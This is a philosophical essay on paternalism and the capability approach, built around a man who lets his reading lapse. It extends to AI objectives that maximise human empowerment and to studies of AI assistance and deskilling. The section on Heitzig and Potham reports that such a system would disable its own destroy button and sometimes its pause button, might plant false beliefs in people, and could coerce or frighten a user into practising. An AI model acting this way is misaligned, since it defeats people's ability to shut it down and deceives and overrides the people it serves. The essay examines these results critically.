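Someone who prefers to measure capabilities at a date could answer that people have to live with the options they have at the time. When the landlord's letter arrives, it doesn't help Frank that he once had ten lives open to him. This is a fair point, but it applies to every choice that closes off others. Davis and Wells (2016), in *Transformation without Paternalism*, give the example of a woman who learns to read, continues her education and takes an advanced degree in ancient Sanskrit literature. Her studies open some careers and may close off other lives she could have led. A government that tried to keep everyone's options as wide as possible at every date would have to discourage her from specialising, and would probably have to discourage people from having children too. Measuring at a date is reasonable only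 for a small set of capabilities that people can't easily do without. Reading is a strong candidate for that set, so the argument about specialising doesn't settle Frank's case.

Davis and Wells also object to snapshots. Development agencies often judge a project by comparing literacy or illness before and after it, which ignores how the change came about. Davis and Wells compare this to a familiar criticism of utilitarianism. A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare may sacrifice one person to benefit others, and an agency that cares only about the end state may sacrifice a person's present interests to benefit her future self. They hold that nobody may be "forced to be free", even for the sake of that future self.

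The comparison is imperfect, because the Frank who does the exercises at fifty is the same man who can read his letters at sixty. People often make sacrifices like this for themselves, and we call it prudence. But because Frank is the one who both makes the effort and benefits from it, he also has a strong claim to decide whether it is worthwhile.

### Involuntary choices and shared practices

The calculation assumes that the person really chooses at the first date. Suppose Frank believed that reading, like riding a bicycle, is a skill people never lose. His decision would then rest on a mistake, and somebody should tell him. Or suppose he stopped because print had become blurred and he was too embarrassed to have his eyes tested. The city could do quite a lot for him on grounds of soft paternalism, and it would be trying to give him a choice he didn't have.

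Some obstacles to choice are harder to see. Davis and Wells discuss the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who observed that many poor people feel little control over their lives and doubt that their choices can lead to a better future. Such people are not irrational, since they make difficult decisions every day about unreliable clinics and unsafe water, but they may see no connection between an hour of practice tonight and a life they would like to lead. If Frank stopped reading because he had given up on anything changing, an evening class would give him only a limited opportunity unless he also had some reason to believe it could improve his life.

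People who love reading may regard every decision to give it up as involuntary. To avoid this, the city should use tests that don't depend on what Frank decides. Frank passes three such tests, because he knows the facts, could practise if he wanted to, and sticks to his decision after someone has talked it over with him.

The calculation also changes when a skill is useful only if enough other people keep it up. Suppose the skill is speaking a minority language, and too few people practise it for it to survive. Even someone who practises will then have only two options at the later date. Counted over whole lives, she has

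2 + 2 = 4

lives, two that begin with practice and two that don't. If everyone had to practise, the language would survive and she would have eight. A requirement then gives each person more freedom by either method of counting. If enough people would practise anyway, each already has ten lives and the requirement again reduces them to eight.

People can sometimes solve this problem by agreement. Davis and Wells describe Gram Vikas, an Indian organisation that helps villages build water and sanitation systems, but only if the whole community commits itself. An assembly of all the adults discusses the proposal for many months before deciding whether to sign a contract. Several hundred villages, with more than 150,000 people, had joined by the time Davis and Wells wrote. On their account, individual villagers have no veto, so a majority can still bind someone who disagrees, but it does so to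 provide something that none of them could have alone. This doesn't apply to Frank, because his neighbours can go on reading without him.

### Keeping the class open

The city could simply offer Frank a class and accept that he may never come. If he never does, at sixty he will be unable to read but able to learn again. Such a promise has to be fairly precise to be worth much. For example, the city might promise that any adult who wants to read can reach a useful level within a year. It would then need to hold classes when people with jobs can attend and provide teachers who know how to teach adults.

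In the meantime, Frank would still have to deal with the landlord's letter. An advice office could read it to him, or the law could require landlords to explain important notices by telephone. Begon proposes defining capabilities as control over parts of life, and by that definition these measures would let Frank keep control over his housing without being able to read. They are imperfect substitutes for reading, because he would have to share his private business with strangers and couldn't check whether they had left anything out. But at fifty he can weigh those drawbacks for himself, and he may reasonably think that ten years of exercises would be worse.

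According to Claassen, how far a capability theory will have to promote functionings depends on how high it sets its thresholds, how long its list of capabilities is, and how it treats people's responsibility for capabilities they lose through their own choices.

If the city promises only that people can read a road sign and a medicine label, Frank may get enough practice from ordinary life to stay above the threshold. If it promises that they can follow a newspaper, he is probably already below it. Even then, he might need only modest practice, since Davis and Wells remark in a note that literacy doesn't require always reading. Shortening the list of capabilities would help people who have given up singing or chess, but not Frank, because nearly every list includes some form of reading.

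Both factors reduce the number of people a government has reason to push. Neither determines what the government may do to the rest, which depends mostly on whether people are responsible for capabilities they knowingly give up. If they are, the city has done its duty by Frank. If they aren't, it must restore his ability to read each time he lets it lapse, and compulsion may begin to look like the cheaper way to fulfill that duty.

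The city can respect Frank's decision to stop without punishing him for it, by letting him come back free of charge at a small cost to taxpayers. Holding him responsible could be harsh if it meant turning him away from the class at sixty or charging him a price he couldn't pay. Free return is easy to recommend for evening classes, but less so for capabilities that are expensive to restore, such as mobility after many years of inactivity. Taxpayers might then have a complaint of their own. A requirement to exercise that aimed to spare them the expense would not be paternalistic, though it would still restrict people's liberty.

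### From encouragement to coercion

Claassen also places the means of promoting functionings on a scale from encouragement to coercion. At the mild end, the city could phone Frank to tell him about the class. It could go further by enrolling him automatically and letting him withdraw, or by paying him to attend. At the coercive end, it could fine him for not attending.

The telephone call leaves Frank free and gives him reasons he can assess for himself, so it isn't paternalistic in either sense. The fine is paternalistic in both senses. Automatic enrolment and payment still raise the complaint about judgement, as they did with swimming.

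Still, the case for compulsion weakens as gentler methods bring more people back to reading. If a call and a welcoming teacher bring back most people who have stopped, a fine would mainly affect those who have heard the case for reading and rejected it. Their refusals are the most clearly voluntary, and so the hardest to justify overriding.

### Asking before changing people

Davis and Wells think that anyone who sets out to change people's lives should first get those people's free and informed consent. They take the idea from medical ethics. People should know in advance what a project aims to do, what burdens it is likely to place on them and how uncertain the benefits are, and they should be free to say no.

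Their main example is an Oxfam project in Pakistan that taught women to read. Sabina Alkire evaluated it in *Valuing Freedoms*, a book about assessing development projects by their effect on capabilities. The women joined, with the permission of their fathers or husbands, mainly because the project's promoters said literacy would make them more employable. Oxfam also wanted to empower them, but the promoters didn't emphasise this and may not have explained it. The women couldn't get jobs, because no suitable workplace in the area would employ women. Yet they reported that the classes had empowered them, and they valued this greatly.

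The project succeeded by a before-and-after comparison. Davis and Wells are uneasy about it, because the women agreed to spend their time on one thing and got another. If they had known there were no jobs, they might have stayed at home. They were glad afterwards, but such gratitude is weak evidence that a project was legitimate. Alkire herself noted that political or religious indoctrination could pass the same test, since people who go through it often value what they have become.

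This matters for Frank because the most tempting argument for compelling him to read is that he would thank the city later. He might, and his thanks would be some evidence that reading had improved his life, but the city would have obtained that evidence by changing the person who judges. Davis and Wells think people's later opinions can be reliable, but only if the change respected people's ability to manage their own lives over time.

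One could object that people can't give informed consent to a change in their own values, because they can't know beforehand how the new values will feel. Davis and Wells reply that poor people all over the world already decide whether to marry, have children, convert to a religion or move to a foreign city, and that nobody should presume they are incompetent to decide about a literacy class. Organisers can also help people imagine the result. Members of indigenous peoples have visited finished dams and mines before deciding about similar projects on their own land, and prospective students can meet women who have completed the class.

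The city could do the same for Frank by introducing him to someone who went back to reading at fifty-five. Meeting that person might also lead him to reconsider a preference he formed when he had fewer choices, without anyone deciding for him what he should want. If he still said no, the principle would require the city to stop.

Consent could also work in the other direction. Suppose that at thirty, when he still read easily, Frank had asked the city to keep pestering him if he ever stopped. Pestering him at fifty would then follow his own instructions, and would be much less paternalistic than pestering a man who had never asked. But he might have changed his mind for good reasons, and then his earlier consent would be a poor excuse for ignoring what he says now. Such an arrangement is safest if he can cancel it, perhaps after a short delay in case he is acting on a passing mood.

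### Whether forced practice does people good

Olsaretti (2005) might expect reading under compulsion to do people no good, because she thinks functionings improve people's lives only if they endorse them. A requirement to read would then be pointless. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, develops the argument with a flight attendant who exercises every week because her airline would otherwise ground her for gaining weight. Without the rule she would still exercise, though perhaps a little less, and entirely for her own sake. Intropi thinks the threat can weaken or destroy her endorsement of something she would have chosen anyway.

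If he is right, compulsory reading could harm people who already read for pleasure as well as people like Frank. In the city of 1,000, it might spoil reading for some of the 900 to help the other 100. This probably depends on how intrusive the rule is. Few keen readers would notice a law that required an hour of reading a month, but many would resent having to prove they had obeyed it.

Olsaretti's claim is about how people tend to react, so it has exceptions. Intropi accepts one for basic biological functionings, since most people would be glad to be alive and well fed even if they had no choice about it. Olsaretti's example of something people would be unlikely to value if forced is taking part in a community. Reading seems to fall somewhere between the two, because some adults would resent a compulsory class throughout while others would come to enjoy it.

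Olsaretti's argument counts strongly against forcing a functioning for its own sake, but much less strongly against forcing it for the sake of a later capability. The city wants Frank to be able to read at sixty, when he will be free to read or not. He could then wholeheartedly endorse reading a letter from his daughter even if he had hated every lesson, just as many adults are glad they can play the piano although they loathed practising.

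Another point that Intropi takes from Olsaretti does apply to training. If people have real alternatives, a government that sees them functioning has more reason to believe that they endorse what they are doing. If Frank goes to a voluntary class every week, he probably thinks it worthwhile, but the city can infer very little from his attendance if he goes to avoid a fine. The city could question him about his attitudes, but Intropi thinks liberals should be wary of officials who do that. Making the class voluntary therefore gives the city a way to find out whether its teaching is any good.

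Intropi also considers whether it is enough for people to believe they are free. If Frank thought the class was voluntary, he might endorse it even if the city would have fined him for leaving. Intropi replies that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state should not deceive them when they don't. This seems right, but it relies on a separate objection to manipulation, because endorsement alone doesn't explain what is wrong with deceiving people.

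### The case for caring whether people function

Several philosophers reject the assumption behind all these replies, that a capability theory should resist pressure to promote functionings. *Policy without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) describes a long-standing conflict in theories of justice between respecting people's autonomy and promoting their well-being. The capability approach is meant to do both. Frank's case forces a choice between them, and someone who cares more about well-being might reasonably say that whether he reads should matter on this approach.

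Richard Arneson is the clearest defender of this position. In *Perfectionism and Politics* (2000), he argues that some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them, and that governments may promote such things. In *Two cheers for capabilities* (2010), he considers what standard an egalitarian should use to decide who is worse off. If the standard is how good people's lives are objectively, Frank may be badly off even though he doesn't mind. Claassen classes the chapter as a defence of a perfectionist capability theory.

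This argument is serious, and Sen and Nussbaum can't easily dismiss it, because they too refuse to treat contentment as proof that a person's life is going well. Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on the approach can't avoid promoting a particular conception of the human good. If she is right, a city that pays for literacy classes has already judged that reading is good for people, so it can't claim to be neutral about whether Frank should read.

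But the city doesn't have to enforce its opinion. It could think that Frank's life would be better if it included reading, and still think that he is entitled to choose a worse life. Even a government that cared only about how well his life went would have to consider the drawbacks of making him attend lessons. He would lose his evenings and might feel humiliated in a classroom, and the lessons might not work if he were determined to ignore them. On Arneson's view, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits, and for most adults in Frank's position they probably would. But where compulsion would be effective and have few drawbacks, Arneson could approve of it, while an opponent of hard paternalism would still reject it.

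Wolff and De-Shalit give a different reason to pay attention to functionings. Their book *Disadvantage* (2007), which Robeyns counts among the capability theories, defines disadvantage as the lack of genuine opportunities for secure functionings, so people should be able to count on keeping what they have achieved. By this test, Frank looks worse off than he thinks he is. His letters get answers only because his daughter is nearby and willing to help. If she moves away or they quarrel, he could miss an eviction notice.

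Frank could be made more secure by improving his reading or by giving him a right to help from an advice office, which he might prefer. Because Wolff and De-Shalit are concerned with genuine opportunities, their definition doesn't imply that anyone should force him to read. But it does give the city a good reason to ask what will happen to him when his present arrangements fail, and to discuss this with him while he can still do something about it.

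Claassen later set out his own theory in *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), arguing that citizens are entitled to the capabilities they need for "navigational agency", the ability to move freely and autonomously between social practices, such as different jobs, religions and kinds of family. That purpose is the basis for both the list of capabilities and their thresholds. On this view, society has no duty to teach people a skill they don't need for moving between practices, however admirable the skill is.

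Reading passes this test in a modern city. If Frank can't read, he will find it hard to change jobs, deal with officials or join a political party. The city therefore has a reason to help him keep reading, even if it doesn't think readers lead better lives. But the freedom to move between practices must include the freedom to leave one, and Frank has left reading. If the city fined him to make him read again, it would restrict his agency at fifty to protect his agency at sixty. It would again have to decide whether to measure agency at a given time or over his whole life.

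Claassen's standard suggests a reasonable limit on compulsion, which is easiest to justify when a choice would leave someone unable to navigate at all, including unable to reverse the choice. This applies to selling oneself into slavery and to a child who would grow up without learning to read, but not to Frank, as long as he can still find the class, get a place in it and learn.

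## AI objectives that aim to widen human options

Many disputes about paternalism are over who should judge what is good for someone. Some AI researchers want to build systems that make no such judgement about the people they help. An AI assistant usually tries to work out what its user wants and help them achieve it. But Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that people's goals change and that observers often can't identify them. They propose that an AI system should increase what people are able to do, whatever they turn out to want.

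Some proposed AI objectives give a mathematical form to the standard approach of promoting capabilities instead of functionings. An AI system's objective is the quantity its designers build it to increase. In these proposals, that quantity depends on which options a person has, and she decides which to take. The designers therefore need a way to assign a number to her options.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

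Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed such a number in 2005. They wanted one measure that would suit anything that senses and acts, so that designers would not have to write a new goal for every case. They took the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a line can carry. A person's actions are like messages sent down the line, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Her empowerment is

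E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is her action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the state of the world afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about her action by looking at the result. Each p(a) assigns probabilities to the actions, and the formula uses the one that makes I(A; S) highest.

Suppose a resident has a heating dial with eight settings, and each setting reliably produces a different temperature. She has three bits of empowerment over her heating, because 2³ = 8. If the dial does nothing, she has none. She also has none if every setting produces a random temperature, because no one could then tell from the temperature which setting she chose.

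Her empowerment score doesn't depend on whether she touches the dial. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, the behaviour that gives the maximum is used to score her situation, not to predict what she will do. Empowerment therefore distinguishes Sen's two hungry people as he wanted. The one who fasts has four combinations to choose from, which gives two bits, while the one who starves has only one bit.

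The main weakness of Carter's proposal to value freedom as such also applies to this measure, which counts options without weighing their importance. A choice among forty breakfast cereals scores 5.3 bits, while a choice between giving birth with a midwife and without one scores one bit.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham think channel capacity isn't clearly connected to people's ability to attain goals. They propose a different measure, which they say was inspired by Sen's capability approach.

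The measure starts with a person's possible goals, each defined as a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. For each goal, her goal-attainment capability C is roughly the probability that she would reach it if it were her goal, reduced a little for delay. C is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor just below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a C of about 0.97.

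The calculation uses a model of how people pursue a given goal, including the mistakes they make. An option that someone would never manage to use therefore adds very little to the result. This is closer to Sen's idea of a real opportunity than channel capacity, which does not account for human error.

Her individual power, I, combines all the possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has zero bits.

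The next stage combines different people's power in a way that protects those who have least. At the mildest setting that gives this protection, taking away one person's last bit is never worth it for the sake of one other person who also has a single bit, however much the second person would gain. A similar formula combines power over time. For one person with a certain future, with both inequality-aversion parameters at 1 and no discounting, long-term power is

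L = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

where I₁, I₂ and so on are her power at each date. Because of the minus signs, a date at which she has very little power lowers the total a lot. Heitzig and Potham's own formula requires some discounting of later dates, so this version is a limiting case. The system tends to choose actions that raise L, but it doesn't always choose the top-scoring one, in case the score is wrong.

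One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms says that a person's power may depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. Somebody still has to supply the list of possible goals, even though the axiom seems to rule out any judgement about how she should live. If the list includes forty goals about cereal and two about childbirth, the cereal goals will dominate the total. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest that designers could instead count every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the designers' model divides the world into states. They also suggest deriving the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would probably suit people with ordinary goals best. So the objection that any selection already judges for people still applies,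 although the selection now happens inside a technical model where few users would think to look for it.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how a system with this objective would behave in very simple situations. One concerns the length of menus. A system that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Theirs would stop at about

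k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves her goal. With ζ at 2, someone with a β of 2 would get about six options and someone with a β of 3 about nineteen.

On the liberty definition of paternalism, a short menu is hardly an interference if she can ask for the full list. On the judgement definition, it is more suspect, because its length depends on an estimate of how badly she chooses. But under the formula, with nineteen options and a β of 3, she would pick the one she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time, so many people might ask for a shorter menu.

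Heitzig and Potham also consider orders that people give by mistake. Suppose someone presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it very slightly, because of the added delay and because she may press the wrong button while confirming. The system would therefore ask once and then obey.

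This is soft paternalism at most, like stopping the man at the damaged bridge. The system checks whether she meant to give that order, not whether the order is wise.

Their result about off switches is more worrying. They imagine a person who has more power with the system's help than without it. The system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most versions of the example, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if it predicts she will press it too often. In one set of simulations, she had 100 bits of power with help and 90 without. When there was a real chance that she would destroy the system, it left the pause button enabled only if the probability of her pressing it at any given opportunity was below about one in eleven.

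A person might understand all this and still want to get rid of the system, perhaps because she would rather manage on her own, even with fewer options. If the system disabled the button to preserve her power, it would override her voluntary choice. That is hard paternalism if having more power counts as being better off. The system could do this without guessing what she wants. It could respect her decision only if it gave that decision more weight than the options she would lose.

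### What Heitzig and Potham expect but have not proved

Heitzig and Potham conjecture that the system would give someone the means to harm herself only if it believed she most probably wouldn't use them that way. It would weigh the power she gains by having the means against the power she would lose by using them. Withholding the means from a person in a passing crisis could be soft paternalism. But the same reasoning applies to an experienced climber who has thought carefully about the risk and asks for help with a dangerous route. The calculation includes the options she would lose in a fall, but gives no special weight to her judgement that the climb is worth the danger.

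Heitzig and Potham also suspect that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, and they suggest adding a penalty to discourage this. For example, the system might tell each of two neighbours that the other has already agreed to share the cost of a fence. Both might get their fence, but the system would have bypassed their reasoning, which is paternalistic in Cholbi's sense.

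Their intuition is that the system would teach useful skills, since skills let people reach more goals. This is plausible when a skill adds something the system can't provide, but less clear when the system can do the task whenever the person asks. If an assistant will always write a person's letters, she can already reach the goal of having a letter sent, so learning to write would add little to her score.

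They propose reducing this kind of dependence by having designers make the system assume that, at each step, it has a small chance of breaking down or starting to act at random. A person who can't write would then lose a great deal in some of the futures the system considers, so the system would have a reason to help her learn. How much it teaches would depend on the probability the designers choose. If they set it at one failure in a thousand years, the system would have very little reason to teach anyone.

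### Frank's reading in bits

Suppose an AI system that aims to widen human options runs the home of Frank, who is letting his reading ability decline. It can lock his television each evening until he has done a reading exercise.

With the option counts from the two-date example, locking the television gives Frank one option now (0 bits) and eight later (3 bits). If the system leaves him free, he has two options now (1 bit) and, because the system expects him not to practise, two later (1 bit).

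| | Bits now | Bits at each later date | Plain sum, one later date | Sum inside L, one later date | Sum inside L, two later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice required | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Frank left free | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the system adds up the bits, compulsion scores 3 and freedom scores 2. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining dates instead gives the higher score to the option with the smaller sum inside the logarithm. With one later date, freedom scores higher, because the formula heavily penalizes leaving Frank with no choice this year. With two later dates, compulsion scores higher, and its lead grows with every further date. Since Frank probably has decades ahead of him, the system would lock the television.

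This illustration counts only what Frank can settle at each date. Heitzig and Potham's full metric also counts, at the first date, goals that he could reach later by choosing to practise, because it scores each goal by how he would act if he had it. If each of the ten lives in the two-date example counts as one goal, Frank has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at the first date if he is free and 3 bits if he has to practise. Freedom's lead at that date shrinks from 1 bit to about 0.3, because eight of the ten lives begin with practice and so remain open under the requirement. If he is free and doesn't practise, he still has only 1 bit at the later date instead of 3. The sum inside the logarithm is now 0.6 for freedom and 0.25 for compulsion, so compulsion wins even with one later date.

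In that case, the system would leave Frank free only if it put the chance that he would practise anyway above about 93 per cent. It would also leave him free if it counted only his power at the first date. The case for compelling him comes from adding a separate score for each later date. A designer who chooses to add up scores this way has taken a position on whether Frank may give up options he doesn't want, probably without seeing it as a question about paternalism.

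The system would score even higher if it persuaded Frank to practise. He would then have 3.3 bits now and 3 later, and the sum inside the logarithm would fall to 0.225. This is a good result if the system gives him reasons and lets him weigh them. But the score would be the same if it frightened him with stories about eviction, because the metric measures what he can reach, not how the system changed his mind.

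### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Heitzig and Potham's results are theoretical. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a related objective and tested it with programmers. The assistant suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept or ignore.

The method assumes that a programmer has little influence when her next line is predictable, because typing it conveys almost no information about where the program is going. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when she reaches a real decision.

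To train it, the researchers cut off finished programs at random points. A language model estimated how likely the text after each cut was, given the text before it. The researchers chose the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to produce that continuation. The training needed no user ratings or guesses about users' aims. It used 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by another language model in place of a human programmer. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate with this assistant was nearly three times that with a version trained on continuations of fixed length.

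Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two programming problems, first for 25 minutes with no help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same model without the special training and with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

| | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
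|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also rated the empowerment assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but with 18 people that could easily be chance. They preferred the empowerment assistant even though it did less of their work. Judging by the figures, each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the other assistant's.

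This assistant comes much closer to avoiding paternalism than the system that locks Frank's television. It only makes suggestions, and it tries to leave decisions to the programmer. But "predictable" means predictable to a language model, so a programmer with an unusual plan may keep getting suggestions that suit a more ordinary one. She can ignore them, though they may still nudge her towards the usual solution.

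However, Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether using the assistant changed what people could do without it. Participants worked unaided only at the start, and the study ended with a questionnaire. The researchers trained the assistant to get the programmer quickly to the next point where her choice matters, taking her abilities as given. Their training method does not distinguish an expert, for whom writing the predictable lines is a chore, from a beginner, who may need the practice.

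Widening a user's options can narrow other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do. One that tried to infer the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 per cent. Counting the bystander's empowerment as well often protected the bystander, but the user then reached fewer goals. The bystander's loss isn't paternalism, because it is a side effect of helping the user and isn't imposed for the bystander's own good.

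### Assistance that starts from basic capabilities

London and Heidari (2024), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also formalize the capability approach for AI, but they reject the idea that more options are enough. Within Sen's capability set Q, they pick out two smaller sets. One contains the ways of living that keep a person above a minimum level of each fundamental capability, taking Nussbaum's list of ten as the fundamental capabilities. The other contains the lives that are best by her own considered values, meaning that no available life does at least as well on all her goals and better on at least one.

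London and Heidari say a system provides a weak benefit if it only adds options to Q, as when a smart speaker lets someone play music without picking up her phone. To provide a meaningful benefit, it must improve a person's fundamental capabilities or help them pursue their own plans. The forty cereals would therefore be only a weak benefit, unless breakfast were central to the person's idea of a good life.

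They also list unjustified paternalism among the ways in which an AI system can wrong people, along with coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. They illustrate the justified kind with two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think such interference is justified only if it meets four conditions:

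- The person interfering knows what the other would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- The other is unaware of some fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The interference does not burden him more than the mistake would.

Locking Frank's television clearly fails this test. He knows his reading is fading, and anyone who thinks he has missed something has ten years to tell him. Software that stops a man from sending emails while drunk can pass, especially if he installed it himself when sober. A monitoring device that a daughter installs in her mother's home fails if the mother cares more about privacy than safety. London and Heidari add that estimates of other people's values are often wrong, so designers should keep paternalism to a minimum even where it could be justified in principle.

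Their framework therefore protects Frank better than Heitzig and Potham's does, because it permits an interaction only if it leaves him able to live at least as well, by his own values, as he could before. But someone has to find out what those values are, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. The framework also requires a view about which capabilities are fundamental. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham object that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile and that a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it.

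London and Heidari describe the difficulty fairly, but their own approach faces a version of it when designers choose the possible goals. They at least make the choice openly, so a user who disagrees with the list of goals can object. An assistant could also ask people what they value, as long as it treated their answers as instructions they could revise.

London and Heidari's model leaves out how a person's skills change over time. They accept that people build skills through practice, but their model covers only what a person can do when she interacts with the system. By this measure, an assistant that reads all of Frank's letters to him is simply a benefit, even if he can no longer read them himself ten years later. They say that the choice of time span is itself an ethical matter, and they leave it open.

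## What AI assistants do to skills that need practice, and what follows for their design

If an assistant reads Frank's letters to him, he finds out what they say but gets no practice in reading. With an assistant's help, a student can hand in an essay without having written one, and a programmer can deliver working code that she couldn't have produced herself. An assistant can give people much of what they would use a skill to get, while the skill stops growing or declines.

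Researchers have tested both whether people learn less when they use AI and whether experienced people who use it lose skills they already have. So far, the evidence for reduced learning is much stronger.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of Python code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half worked alone, and half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

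People who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the trial shows averages of about 50 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without. (Anthropic makes the assistant Claude, and Tamkin works there.) The assistant did not save significant time either, partly because some people spent several minutes composing their questions. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them on their own.

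Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups by how they had worked with it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
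| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to understand. Still, some people who let the assistant write the code did well on the quiz, which suggests that people can learn from work the assistant does for them.

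The trial also gave people little reason to learn, because they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. A programmer who expected to use Trio every day for two years would probably ask more questions.

### Practice with and without an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in more familiar skills. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. In the largest, people practised on fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. Of the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of these problems, and those who never had it solved 77 per cent. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension,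 the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

Another of their experiments found a wider gap in arithmetic, 57 against 74 per cent, but that figure is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and someone with an assistant could solve three without being able to do fractions.

In the reading experiment, people who lost the assistant also gave up more often. They skipped 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent in the other group. In the largest experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

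In that experiment, 61 per cent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. Those who had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent, presumably because people who are good at fractions don't need help. Because users may already differ in skill, comparisons between types of user are weaker evidence than comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

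Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. More likely, people who worked alone got some useful practice, while people who had grown used to instant answers were less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might not have lasted until the next day.

An assistant that gives full answers only on request may do less harm. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave fraction problems to 704 British adults. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40 per cent of people with the plain version ever asked. People with that version later solved 62 per cent of the test problems, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to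 rule out a sizeable loss.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 adults who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could buy hints. All groups improved. In the final round, people who had been offered cheap hints were as accurate as people who had been offered none, but they took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92. How much people improved depended on how long they worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints made no clear difference.

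Experiments with schoolchildren fit the same explanation. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two ways of practising mathematics with AI at a high school. According to Maier and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better during practice but worse in the later exam than students without AI, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. A version that gave hints and withheld full solutions prevented the loss but produced no gain over practising without AI. Because these students were minors, the experiment is evidence about how people learn but offers little guidance on what a designer may impose on adults.

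### A gain across 19 universities

The largest trial so far, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found that AI helped students learn. It followed 7,200 students over three semesters and randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their instructors at once or a term later. Instructors built tutors, practice exams and simulated business clients for students to question. Most of them required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

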